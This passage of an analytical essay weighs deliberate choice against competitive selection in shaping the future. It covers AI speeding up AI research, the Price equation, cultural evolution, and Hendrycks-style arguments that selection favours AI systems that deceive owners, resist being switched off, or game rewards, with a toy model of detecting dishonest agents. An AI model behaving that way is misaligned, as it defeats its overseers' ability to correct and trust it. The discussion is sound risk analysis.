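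Developers have since built a partial version. According to Chan and colleagues, models in mathematics and coding attempt problems themselves and learn from whether they succeed. The research group Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures of AI ability, apparently because of "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist estimates in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the rate of progress about doubled on one of these measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. That is a real break in the trend, but it is tiny compared with the jump from genes to culture.

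Pope doesn't rule out a rapid acceleration, which could happen if AI does AI research or keeps improving the data it learns from. But Pope thinks the evidence should come from AI development, not from human prehistory.

### AI research in 2026

AI already does a good deal of AI research. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. This estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The share is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. If people did as much work as before and AI added the other 26 per cent, the total would be only 1.35 times as large. The gain could be bigger, because AI also helps people with their part.

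Anthropic's staff also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), who works at the evaluation group METR, calculates that coding tools must have made each researcher more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. A more productive researcher may still have to wait for a computer to finish an experiment.

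The rate at which the models themselves improve is a more informative measure. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

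Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which real research often lacks. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

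Nostalgebraist explains the speed-up differently. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were then too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's models have also sped up once, by a similar amount, but not until late 2025, and the reason may be that Anthropic benefited from reasoning models later. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but it attributes the pace since then mostly to AI.

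OpenAI's figures show a more dramatic change, in pretraining loss. A language model is first trained to predict text, and this loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. Since February 2026, the loss has fallen about seven times as fast as from 2022 to 2025.

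This does not necessarily mean that AI sped up the research. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger models, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If a company caught up this way, its progress would jump and then return to something like its old pace.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. In the recent data, by contrast, the loss broke its trend but the capability indices did not. Techkoll's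 *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

Even if AI caused all of the speed-up at Anthropic, progress that has doubled in pace once need not keep accelerating. Better research tools could have raised k, the overall speed, while leaving the ratio of λ to β below 1. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that period, but one increase in speed is very little evidence about whether another will follow.

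Erdil has argued that full automation is a long way off. This is compatible with his earlier estimate of 1.25 for the ratio, because the simple condition applies only once AI can do all the research.

Repeating METR's study a year later could help settle the matter. If Anthropic's speed-up was a single step, its models should still be improving at about twice the old rate. If AI's contributions are compounding, the models should be improving faster than that, even after METR allows for any new computers and staff.

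## How to tell whether an outcome was intended or selected

Fast or slow change, in AI or anything else, could lead to a future people want or one they don't. In *Intelligence or Evolution?*, a post from October 2021, Kumar asks whether someone wanted an outcome or selective forces favoured it. The "someone" can be one capable agent or a few. Selective forces include natural selection, market competition and situations in which each person's best move leads to a result that nobody likes. Kumar counts an outcome as selected only if no one was trying to produce it.

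Kumar is unsure which explanation will fit the future better. One reason to expect intention to matter more is that people very often want something, plan for it and get it. A more theoretical reason is that an ideally rational agent has accurate beliefs and takes the actions most likely to achieve its goals, so the more capable an agent becomes, the better its goals should predict what happens. But neither reason accounts for other agents, whose goals may conflict, as when two perfect chess players both want to win and at most one can.

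The case for selection is that it explains a lot about which creatures and ideas are common today, and that the world looks more like a competitive market than a single decision-maker. Someone who expects this to continue could argue that no agent will pull far ahead of the rest, and that cooperation has limits, despite the trend from single cells to animals and from tribes to civilisations.

### Crediting the winner

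One reader of the post asked why both explanations couldn't be true, since companies plan carefully but can still go bankrupt. Kumar agrees that both can be good explanations at different scales, but wants to know which will dominate in the long run. Kumar also thinks that "both" mostly favours selection, because it implies that no intelligence ever escapes selection for good. This seems too quick to me. Selection would equally never escape intelligence, since people's plans would always affect which variants survive. Another reader pointed out that inventions such as writing and trade networks can strengthen both intelligence and selection.

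A harder objection arises when some people want a thing to happen and others want to prevent it. If it happens, we can credit the winners' intention or whatever made them win. The winners' own account may not help, because people are good at describing their past behaviour as more rational than it was.

Kumar wonders whether we could use the Shapley value to divide the credit. This method from game theory gives each contributor the amount it adds, averaged over every order in which the contributors could have joined. If a campaign needs both hard-working organisers and a catchy slogan to succeed, each gets half the credit. But to use the method, we have to know what would have happened without each contributor, which is usually what is in dispute.

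Kumar would lean towards intention if the same group kept anticipating its rivals and getting its way. Suppose eight factions want different things and a fair lottery settles each dispute. Some faction wanted each outcome, but wanting it made no difference. If one faction won five disputes in a row, we should doubt the lottery was fair, because the chance that a fair lottery would give some faction all five wins is about 1 in 4,000. But the faction might be winning because it is larger or because its ideas are easier to remember, rather than because it plans well.

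A better test is to ask whether the outcome would have changed if the winners had wanted something else. A skilled planner who had wanted the opposite would probably have got it. But if an idea spread because it was catchy, its supporters could not have spread a dull one just by preferring it.

Markets are hard to classify because customers choose what to buy. Kumar counts them as evolution because no unified agent is producing the outcome it wants. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, instead asks whether someone set up the competition for a purpose. For example, a city that asks builders to bid for a bridge is using competition to get an outcome it has chosen. Assadi's distinction seems more useful, although many real markets grew up without a founder and acquired rules later.

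### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that separates selection from other sources of change:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The Price equation compares a population with its successors. For each member of the first population, z is the value of some trait and w is fitness, which here means the number of successors it leaves. A bar over a letter means the average, so w̄ is average fitness and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from the first population to its successors. For a single member, Δz is the average trait of its successors minus its own trait, and E(wΔz) is the average of w times Δz over the first population. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of the product wz, minus the product of the averages, w̄z̄. It is positive if members with more of the trait tend to leave more successors.

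The trait can be a category as well as a measurement, because numbers can also represent categories (Mann 2025, *The Price Equation Since Price*). For example, z can be 1 for a village that has a certain practice and 0 for one that doesn't.

In a hypothetical group of 100 villages, half have the practice. Each of these grows quickly and leaves three successor villages, while each of the others leaves one, so average fitness is 2. If every new village does what its parent did, 150 of the 200 new villages have the practice, and its share rises from 0.50 to 0.75. In the equation, the average of w times z is 1.5 and w̄ times z̄ is 1, so the covariance is 0.5. Dividing by the average fitness of 2 gives a first term of 0.25. The second term is zero because no village differs from its parent.

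Now suppose that 40 per cent of the successors of villages without the practice adopt it. That adds 20 villages and brings the share to 170 out of 200, or 0.85. For the villages without the practice, Δz averages 0.4, so E(wΔz) is 0.2 and the second term is 0.10. Of the total rise of 0.35, selection accounts for 0.25 and a change in transmission for 0.10.

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, accepts that the equation is a tautology. Any change can be written as a sum of these two terms, and the terms may be quite different in the next generation. The equation can therefore describe a change that has already happened but cannot predict one.

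The description also depends on who counts as whose successor. Suppose the 20 villages took up the practice by copying their neighbours, and we count them as successors of the villages they copied. Villages with the practice would then have 170 successors instead of 150, and the others would have 30. The first term becomes 0.35 and the second becomes zero, so the whole rise now counts as selection, though nothing in the villages has changed.

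In *Cultural selection* (2024), Lewens argues that it is hard to separate how many cultural offspring something has from how much they resemble it. This problem is common in culture but rare in biology, because biologists can usually tell who an animal's parents are. In Nettle's example, two people keep revising a theory in response to each other's comments, so neither person's ideas simply descend from the other's.

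Family size shows how much the choice can matter. Italian women went from having about five children on average to about two, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* calls it extremely implausible that natural selection caused the decline. If w is the number of daughters a woman has and z is her number of children, the first term is positive almost by definition. Average family size fell because of the second term, which is negative because daughters had fewer children than their mothers.

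But if w is the number of people who learn from someone, the first term could be negative. Nettle mentions this as a possible explanation for small families in general. People may copy those with prestige, and gaining it may leave less time for children.

### Selection on purpose, change by accident

Each term can be intended or unintended, so we can't always treat the first as selection in Kumar's sense and the second as intention. Doing so works for the villages if no one planned their growth and people adopted the practice after thinking it over.

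| | Intended | Not intended |
|---|---|---|
| First term: some variants leave more successors | A plant breeder saves seed only from the sweetest plants | Villages with a practice happen to grow faster |
| Second term: successors differ from their predecessors | Villagers weigh up a practice and adopt it | Singers forget the surprising parts of a song |

The breeder's sweeter plants leave more offspring, so the covariance between sweetness and number of offspring is positive, and selection accounts for all of the change. But the covariance is positive only because the breeder wanted sweeter plants.

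The forgetful singers come from simulations by Nettle. Each simulation ran for 20 generations of 1,000 singers, and every learner learned from five singers in the previous generation. In the first simulation, singers with more predictable songs attracted more learners. In the second, learners chose singers at random but tended to forget details and fill the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, complicated songs brought prestige and attracted more learners, but the learners forgot so much that their own songs still came out simpler.

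Songs became more predictable at almost the same rate in all three simulations. The first term caused the change in the first simulation, and the second term caused it in the other two. In the third, selection pushed the other way throughout. The learners had sought out the most complicated songs they could find, so the result was also the opposite of what they were trying to do.

The clearest case of intention in the second term is what Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson called guided variation in 1985. People copy a technique without being choosy about whom they copy, improve it through their own experience, and pass on the improved version. A baker might learn a recipe from a parent, try longer rising times, and teach an apprentice the one that works best. This can improve bread across a region even if good bakers have no more apprentices than bad ones.

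Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, uses the broader term "biased transformation" for any tendency to change what one copies in a consistent direction. Guided variation is one kind, but according to *Culture without copying or selection*, consistent changes need not depend on intelligence or insight. For example, in experiments Mesoudi describes, people retelling stories about accidental cuts sometimes turned them into stories about bloodletting, and they remembered bloodletting better than other treatments. This may help explain why many societies adopted bloodletting even though it doesn't work. The healers intended to cure people, but their intentions need not explain why this treatment was so widespread.

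The second term also includes changes unrelated to how people think. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* lists mutation and random drift among the term's possible causes in genetics. Mesoudi adds that it can reflect a change in the environment, so even a large second term does not prove that people were altering what they copied.

### Evidence from how a thing was made

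A trend alone is poor evidence of its cause. Mesoudi built a model in which people could either copy the best version of a trait (selective copying) or improve whatever version they copied (biased transformation). Both took the trait to the same maximum. Selective copying produced a slow start followed by a rapid rise, while biased transformation produced a steady rise from the beginning. But the shape of the rise does not reliably show which process caused it, because biased transformation can also start slowly if some people are more prone to it than others.

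Population size may be a better clue. Selective copying was faster in larger populations, which had more variants to choose from, but biased transformation was not, since each person alters what they copy regardless of population size. Some studies find that technology depends on population size but folk tales do not. This would fit with selection playing a larger role in technology, but researchers disagree about the data.

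The best evidence comes from the history of particular objects. The sound holes in violins and their ancestors changed from circles in the tenth century to the modern f shape in the eighteenth, which made the instruments much more powerful. A study that Mesoudi discusses found that the changes were small enough to be accidents of craftsmanship. Makers then copied the instruments that sounded better. In the early nineteenth century, two makers used scientific principles to design violins with new shapes, one like a trapezium and one like a guitar. Both violins sounded worse than the usual one, and neither design caught on.

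Mesoudi reasonably treats the violin's f-shaped holes as a product of cultural selection. But the makers were trying to build violins that sounded good, and they succeeded. They chose which instruments to copy, much as a breeder chooses plants. So they intended the good sound, though no one had to want f-shaped holes in particular.

An inventor can also intend an object but not its effects. Mesoudi (2007) recounts in *Foresight in cultural evolution* that Thomas Edison meant the phonograph mainly for office dictation and opposed its use for music. People's foresight is limited, so the fact that they plan doesn't show that their plans explain what follows. Mesoudi admits, however, that researchers may pick historical cases that suit their argument, and suggests testing a whole database of inventions instead. Inventions that did exactly what their inventors wanted may be several times as common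 as cases like the phonograph.

Even Henrich's example of bitter manioc may involve more intention than first appears. Lewens argues that blind imitation can't explain how the practice of leaving the solid part for two days began, and that people's judgement and a general liking for fermented food must have contributed. If taste was the main reason, the people who started the practice got the flavour they intended and removed more of the cyanide by accident.

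### Farming

Farming changed the lives of nearly everyone, and Assadi argues that no one chose it. Farmers could get more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so their populations grew larger and they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers gradually had to move away, die or become farmers. After thousands of years, almost everyone lived by farming. People with Stone Age technology could not have made a worldwide decision for or against it.

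Assadi uses this account of farming as a precedent for an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes events in a direction almost no one would have chosen. But Assadi presents the account only as a plausible interpretation of the evidence.

The villages in the example above could be farming villages. Farmers who multiplied and displaced their neighbours would contribute to the first term, and hunter-gatherers who took up farming would contribute to the second. With good enough data, archaeologists could estimate both terms and learn how farming spread, but not whether anyone intended it to.

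People certainly planted crops on purpose. A band that lost its hunting grounds to farmers might also have taken up farming on purpose, while wishing that no one had started. It would have been like a company that had to buy new machinery because its competitors had. So people probably didn't intend to create a world of farmers, even though they intended to plant crops.

Asking what would have happened if people had wanted something else gives the same answer. If the first farmers in one valley had preferred to keep hunting, farming would probably have spread from somewhere else, because people in several parts of the world began farming independently.

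Assadi also thinks that most people would have rejected farming if they could have chosen. The evidence is that early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, since no one chose it.

The health evidence is hard to interpret because much of it comes from skeletons. Someone who dies quickly of an infection may have no marks on their bones, while someone who survives it for years can develop visible damage. A rise in damaged skeletons could therefore partly mean that more people survived being ill. Anthropologists call this the osteological paradox. Even if farmers were less healthy, they may have cared more about having stored food, more children, or enough neighbours to defend the village, and we can't learn from their bones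 how they would have weighed these things.

People lacked foresight as well as coordination. Assadi acknowledges that choosing the future requires a great deal of knowledge about long-run consequences. Even if every band on Earth had been able to meet and vote on whether to plant some seeds, they would have had no idea that their descendants would live in cities. This makes farming a strong example of an outcome that no one intended, but a weaker example of competition defeating what people wanted.

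## How competition could steer a world of intelligent agents

Unlike the first farmers, who couldn't have foreseen cities, future people or machines might predict the results of their competition quite well. They might still be unable to avoid those results, because anyone who stopped competing would lose ground to those who carried on. Intelligence would help each of them compete, but it wouldn't let any of them control where the competition led.

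Assadi calls a future evolutionary if the world ends up significantly and lastingly different from what powerful actors would have chosen before the competition began. A compromise they could have agreed on in advance still counts as a choice, even if nobody gets everything they want. An evolutionary future also needn't be bad.

Competition could lead there by two routes. In the first, a set of practices gives such an advantage that everyone has to adopt it, and it then persists. Farming dominated for thousands of years until industry changed which practices were advantageous. If technology eventually stops improving, there may be no later revolution to replace the winning practices.

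In the second route, competition changes what agents want. Their descendants might gain the power to stop competing and choose a future, but competition would already have altered the values that guide their choice. They could be content with a world that their ancestors would have hated.

### Colonists who never settle down

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) describes a case in which every agent plans well. He treats stars as oases in a desert. Colonists land at an oasis, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards other oases. They choose how long to stay, how far and fast the seeds fly, and how tough to make them.

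Hanson assumes that nothing travels faster than light, that colonists' values differ or can change, and that each colony makes its own decisions. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first to arrive gets it. At the front of the expansion, where nearly every oasis is still empty, the number of new colonies that one colony can expect to found is

G = R/(C × A)

Here R is the resources the colony has when it launches, C is the resources one seed requires, and A is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive the flight. A longer stay increases R but delays the launch.

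Suppose that each colony at the front could found two more. Some colonies could launch seeds earlier, accept fewer survivors and pull ahead, so that their descendants became the new front. Others could overtake those descendants in the same way until G, the average number of surviving seeds per colony, had fallen to 1. Below 1, the lineage would tend to die out. Colonists at the front therefore give up all growth in numbers to advance faster.

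For example, suppose one seed in 1,000 survives a flight of ten light-years, which takes 20 years at half the speed of light. A new colony has enough resources to launch one seed, and its resources double every ten years. After 100 years it can launch about 1,000 seeds and expect one survivor. If it waits another ten years, it can expect two. But a lineage that launches after 100 years advances ten light-years every 120 years, while one that launches after 110 years takes 130, so the first lineage covers 10,000 light-years 10,000 years sooner.

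Colonists would also devote a lot of resources to making seeds tougher. If the risk of destruction is the same in every light-year, halving it would raise a one-in-a-trillion chance of survival to one in a million, and halving it again would raise the chance to one in a thousand.

Colonists who would rather stay at a pleasant oasis and build a city would fall behind. Hanson concludes that the front would eventually consist of colonists who mainly value staying there. Those who fell behind would try to catch up if they kept their ancestors' preferences. He compares this expansion to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the tree trunks, because colonists in a hurry would use only resources that support rapid growth.

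This makes it harder to answer Kumar's question of whether someone wanted an outcome or selection favoured it. The colonists at the front want to keep expanding, but they exist because selection removed those who wanted something else. In Assadi's terms, this is an evolutionary future if the people who sent the first ships would not have chosen it.

The step from behaviour to values is the weakest part of the model. A colonist who wants happy cities also has a reason to race first and build later, because otherwise the racers will take the oases. Assadi mentions this strategy. While the race lasts, this colonist behaves like one who cares only about expansion, so selection favours neither over the other. But the strategy works only if the lineage keeps its original aim through every generation of racing and can then defend what it has won.

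The number of generations matters too. Hanson's colonists make many short journeys. *Space races* points out that settlers who travel directly to distant destinations would have few generations, so competition might shape them differently. Crossing 100,000 light-years takes 10,000 journeys of ten light-years, or 100 journeys of 1,000 light-years. Hanson also left out property rights and other kinds of cooperation between colonies. In a later essay, he makes the mix of colonists depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate (Hanson 2008).

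### Traits that don't pay

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what competition might do to minds. In one of his scenarios, minds can run as software, so their owners can copy them and replace parts of them. A firm might find that a specialised program does arithmetic more cheaply than a whole mind, then that other programs are better at remembering, planning and negotiating. If these programs work well together, firms that still use whole minds lose business. Eventually there might be an enormously complex society, with advanced science and technology, in which no one is conscious.

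In Bostrom's other scenario, minds remain conscious but lose most of what makes their lives worth living. Music, dancing and humour may have evolved partly because they show off health and intelligence. If inspecting a mind's program could reveal the same qualities with less effort, time spent on such displays would be wasted. Minds that did nothing but work could then outcompete those that also played.

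Both scenarios require that the things we value use resources and no longer bring a competitive advantage. Nobody knows whether this is true of consciousness. If the kinds of thinking that are useful in business require consciousness, competition won't remove it. Pleasure might also survive because it makes agents work better. Assadi suggests that digital minds could evolve to take more joy in their work, but also that they could evolve a greater fear of underperforming.

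A group can lose a competition without disappearing. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows at 5 per cent a year, while the other spends some of its income on music and grows at 4 per cent. After 500 years, the musical group has less than 1 per cent of the total, but it is more than 300 million times as rich as when it started. Its small share matters only if the other group can conquer it or outbid it for something scarce, such as land. But growth like this couldn't last long in a world of limited resources, so scarcity would probably matter eventually.

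### Selection among AI systems

In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would eventually rule the world. Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, gives a similar warning in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, arguing that AI development will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection.

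The first condition is variation. Companies and armies will adapt AI agents to different jobs and put different limits on them. The second is retention, meaning that later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers reuse programs, data and training methods, or imitate their rivals, and the copying needn't be exact. The third is that some variants spread more than others. Customers adopt the AI systems they find most useful, and developers build on those that succeed.

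Hendrycks then argues that selection will favour selfish behaviour. One agent might have instructions never to break the law, and another only to avoid getting caught. The second has more options, so it will sometimes make more money. A company might prefer the law-abiding agent but choose the other because its competitors have. An agent that is hard to switch off will also tend to last longer, and one that only seems useful may spread as successfully as one that is useful.

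Selection can also produce cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that people would benefit from it. Vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours, who may later return the favour. People would have little to offer AI systems that were better than them at everything. Animals also help their relatives, but AI systems would be much more closely related to one another than to people.

The three conditions imply that there will be some selection, though Hendrycks accepts that its strength is an open question. They don't determine what selection will favour. Dairy cows, for example, vary, resemble their parents and differ in how many calves they have, and selection has made them more useful to people.

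Hendrycks's definition of selfishness makes the conclusion easier to reach. He calls a trait selfish if it helps an AI system spread at people's expense, whether or not the system intends this. He says this often applies when AI takes over someone's job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also applies the word to AI that helps people develop more intelligent AI that they happen to understand less well. In both cases, the AI might be doing what its owner asked. Competition could easily favour this kind of selfishness, but it is harder to show that competition would favour AI that deceives its owner or resists being switched off.

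### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they argue that some processes that meet them are much more Darwinian than others. In a typical wild population, most changes are small and offspring inherit only from their parents. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from anyone, redesign whole systems at once, and have some sense of what a change will do.

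Boudry and Friederich compare AI development with domestication. Breeders decide which animals reproduce and can favour traits such as docility. Even a ruthlessly competitive market might select for obedient AI if customers want it.

The point about borrowing doesn't help their case much, because in the earlier example of the villages, a practice could take over by spreading between neighbours as well as from parent villages to their successors. Foresight is a better reason to expect a different result, but breeders can select only for traits they notice. Farmers have bred calmer cattle, but by using pesticides they have also bred resistant insects without meaning to. AI could resemble the cattle or the insects, depending on how well people can detect unwanted traits and stop them from spreading. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI could become very dangerous if it "went feral"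 and reproduced without human supervision.

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Hendrycks for a formal model and suggested that it include two factors. The first is that people spread the AI systems that please them, and few people look for ruthless assistants. Hendrycks's own example of web browsers supports this, since users abandoned Internet Explorer after it became slow and insecure. The second is that people can tie an AI system's rewards to its results, as some employment contracts do, and stop investing in systems that shirk.

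Rewards don't always work as intended, though. Hendrycks describes an AI agent that was supposed to win a boat race in a computer game. It earned more points by going round in circles and hitting the same three targets, so it never finished the course.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which came out in June 2023, restates Hendrycks's argument in words. But even a very simple model can show what the answer depends on. Suppose that AI agents compete in rounds, and that dishonest agents win 5 per cent more business per round than honest ones. Users catch a share d of the dishonest agents in each round and stop using them. The ratio of dishonest to honest agents is then multiplied every round by

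1.05 × (1 − d)

| Share of dishonest agents caught per round | Rounds for dishonest agents to rise from 1% to half of the total |
|---|---|
| 0% | 94 |
| 2% | 161 |
| 4% | 577 |
| 10% | Never, because they become rarer |

Dishonest agents spread, as Hendrycks fears, only if users catch fewer than about 4.8 per cent of them per round. If users catch more, selection produces something like domestication. If a round lasts a month, the 161 rounds take 13 years, but Hendrycks expects AI generations eventually to last a few minutes or less.

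The table holds d constant, which is optimistic. Dishonest agents that hid better would be more likely to survive, so users could catch a smaller share of them over time unless people kept improving their detection methods. Like Van Valen's predators and prey, each side would have to keep changing to hold its position.

### Losing influence without selfish AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people might lose control even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. It points out that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on.

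If AI can do these things better and more cheaply, each institution has a good reason to replace people. A company that keeps its human managers may lose to one that doesn't. As institutions depend less on people, they have less reason to look after them, so people could lose influence even if nobody wants that to happen. The changes can also reinforce one another. For example, companies that employ hardly anyone could lobby for laws that suit them, and a government that gets most of its taxes from those companies would have less to fear from a strike.

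A serious objection is that working isn't the only source of power. Shareholders control companies they don't work for, and pensioners have plenty of influence in democracies. If AI systems did what people wanted, they could warn people about what was happening and help them negotiate a way to stop it. The argument seems to hold only if AI is less obedient than it first appears or if people can't act together even with excellent advice.

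The second of these is quite possible. In Yudkowsky's example, firms would have had to buy new machinery even if their owners had understood the problem perfectly. Most people also own few shares, and property and voting rights last only as long as someone enforces them. So the objection is good evidence that people would notice if they were losing their influence, but weaker evidence that they would keep it. It also suggests that a small group of owners might keep control while everyone else lost it. That would be much closer to a future someone had chosen, but most people wouldn't want it.

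### Whether the present is a good guide

Competition doesn't seem to control everything rich countries do today. Many restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, for example, although nuclear power is generally safer and more of it could help their economies. Constitutions and religions also preserve decisions people made centuries ago. Assadi accepts that choice seems to matter more than selection in the modern world, but gives two reasons this may not last.

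Most people now live far above subsistence, so they can do things that bring no competitive advantage. But income per person can't grow forever if resources are limited. Even at 1 per cent a year, it would multiply by more than 10^43 in 10,000 years. If population kept growing after total income stopped growing, people could eventually become poor again and have little to spare for anything but survival.

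But the end of growth wouldn't by itself make anyone poor. Population would also have to keep rising, and its growth has slowed as people have chosen smaller families. The argument is more convincing for digital minds. A person needs about 20 years to raise a child, while a program can copy itself in moments and may keep doing so as long as each copy earns enough to pay for its computer.

Assadi's other reason is that technology currently changes too fast for selection to find the most competitive institutions. If groups with a particular institution grow 1 per cent a year faster than the rest, the institution will take about 460 years to spread from 1 per cent of the population to half. If new technology makes it obsolete after 50 years, it will have reached only 1.6 per cent. Once technology stopped changing, the most competitive institutions would have enough time to spread.

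This is a good reason not to treat the past century as typical. A custom that puts its followers at a competitive disadvantage may last for 50 years and still disappear over 500. But the argument depends on how quickly selection works compared with how quickly technology changes, and both speeds could change. Companies can copy a successful AI system within days, so competition among such systems might take effect before technological change slows down. Assadi also allows that new technology could make it easier for people to choose their future, in which case competition might have less power than it does now.

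### Selection in a faster world

We can't infer from either model whether selection or intelligence will decide the future. Hendrycks imagines AI systems that edit their own programs and go through millions of generations in a human lifetime. Bostrom's firms redesign minds part by part. In both scenarios, products of evolution have changed how evolution works and made it much faster, as we would expect from the stage model, but competition still produces a result that almost no one wanted. The steady-process model doesn't imply that selection will decide the future either, since farmers can breed the animals they want without changing how evolution works.

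A faster stage could make selection harder to control. A gene variant with the median advantage in Akbari's data took 10,000 years to rise from 10 to 33 per cent of gene copies. If people had understood and disliked this change, they would have had hundreds of generations to respond. Among AI systems that copied themselves every hour, an equally strong advantage per generation would have the same effect in about two weeks. People would need to notice the change, agree on a response and carry it out within that time, or rely on other AI systems to do so for them.

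## What would let deliberate choice override competition

In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), the physicist David Deutsch argues that nobody can predict the Sun's distant future without knowing what intelligent life will do. According to the standard theory of stars, the Sun will shine steadily for another five billion years or so, then swell to about a hundred times its present diameter and swallow the Earth. But if our descendants are still here, they may want to prevent that. We already know roughly how: they would have to remove matter from the Sun, and no known physics rules that out.

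The colour of the Sun in ten billion years therefore depends on politics, wars and how people treat their children, but not on the Moon's craters. Deutsch doesn't think our small size is an obstacle. In the third century BC, all humans together weighed about 10 million tonnes, but they built the Great Wall of China, which weighs about 300 million tonnes. In an interview with Nautilus, he says that most of what the universe could become depends on beings, on Earth or elsewhere, who can create new explanations.

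People may destroy themselves long before they can move a star. Deutsch replies that this objection is a theory about people and doesn't follow from the laws of physics. Anyone who uses it to predict the Sun's future has already accepted that the prediction depends on human affairs.

This is a good reply, but the Sun's future could depend on intelligent life without anyone having chosen that future, just as bacteria changed the whole atmosphere without intending to. Deutsch mentions that our descendants might quarry the Sun for raw materials. If rival groups each took as much as they could before the others did, they might ruin a star that all of them would rather have kept.

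To choose the Sun's future, our descendants would have to survive, keep the same aims for long enough to act on them, and either agree or be able to ignore those who disagreed. Survival alone would be hard over five billion years, or 50 million centuries. With a one-in-a-million risk of extinction per century, they would have practically no chance. For an even chance, the average risk would have to be about 1 in 72 million per century. Settling many star systems would help, because a single disaster would rarely reach all of them, but the settlers would find it harder to agree.

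### Keeping the same aims

People are bad at passing on their aims. They die, their successors often disagree with them, and the books they leave behind are incomplete and can get lost. Assadi suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people, might succeed. AGI systems needn't age and could store a detailed set of values, and if their goals drifted, it might be possible to reset them to an earlier version.

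Computers can copy information extremely accurately with error correction. Suppose a set of values takes up one gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping in any month. A single copy would pick up about eight errors a month. With three copies, a computer could compare them every month and correct any bit that differed from the other two. An error would then last only if the same bit flipped in two copies in the same month, which would happen about once in 3.5 million years. With five copies, a lasting error would occur about once in a million billion years.

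This calculation assumes that errors in different copies are independent, but an attacker, or a fault in the program that compares the copies, could change all of them at once.

One reader of *Intelligence or Evolution?* argued that Darwinian evolution would stop among superintelligent AI systems, because such a system would willingly use 0.001 per cent of its resources to prevent every copying error, since a descendant with different goals might work against it. It also wouldn't need random mutations to find improvements, because it could design better ones. In the Price equation, the covariance term is zero if every copy has the same goals, and the second term, which measures change during copying, is zero if the copying is exact.

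But that is true only among copies of one system. If ten AI systems start with different goals, error correction preserves the differences between them, and selection can still favour some over others. The reader partly accepts this, but argues that the first system to become powerful enough would stop anyone from creating new rivals. There might then be only a few superintelligences, though they could still end up as "a squabbling mess".

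Another reader objected that error correction can't stop goals from shifting as an AI system gets better at reasoning. A law can stay the same word for word while judges come to interpret it differently. Similarly, a system instructed to make people happy might behave very differently once it learned more about happiness, even if no bit of its instructions had changed.

The first reader replied that a superintelligence would see this danger and make very few risky upgrades, or none, and that it would finish them before spreading to other stars. Making fewer upgrades does greatly reduce the danger. If each has a 1 per cent chance of changing the system's goals, the goals have a 97 per cent chance of surviving three upgrades but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred. However, the reply is much more convincing for a system that has already won than for one with strong rivals, which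 might not be able to stop at three because it could lose to a rival that took more risks.

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in detail that institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They call a feature of the world "locked in" if it will very probably last for a very long time.

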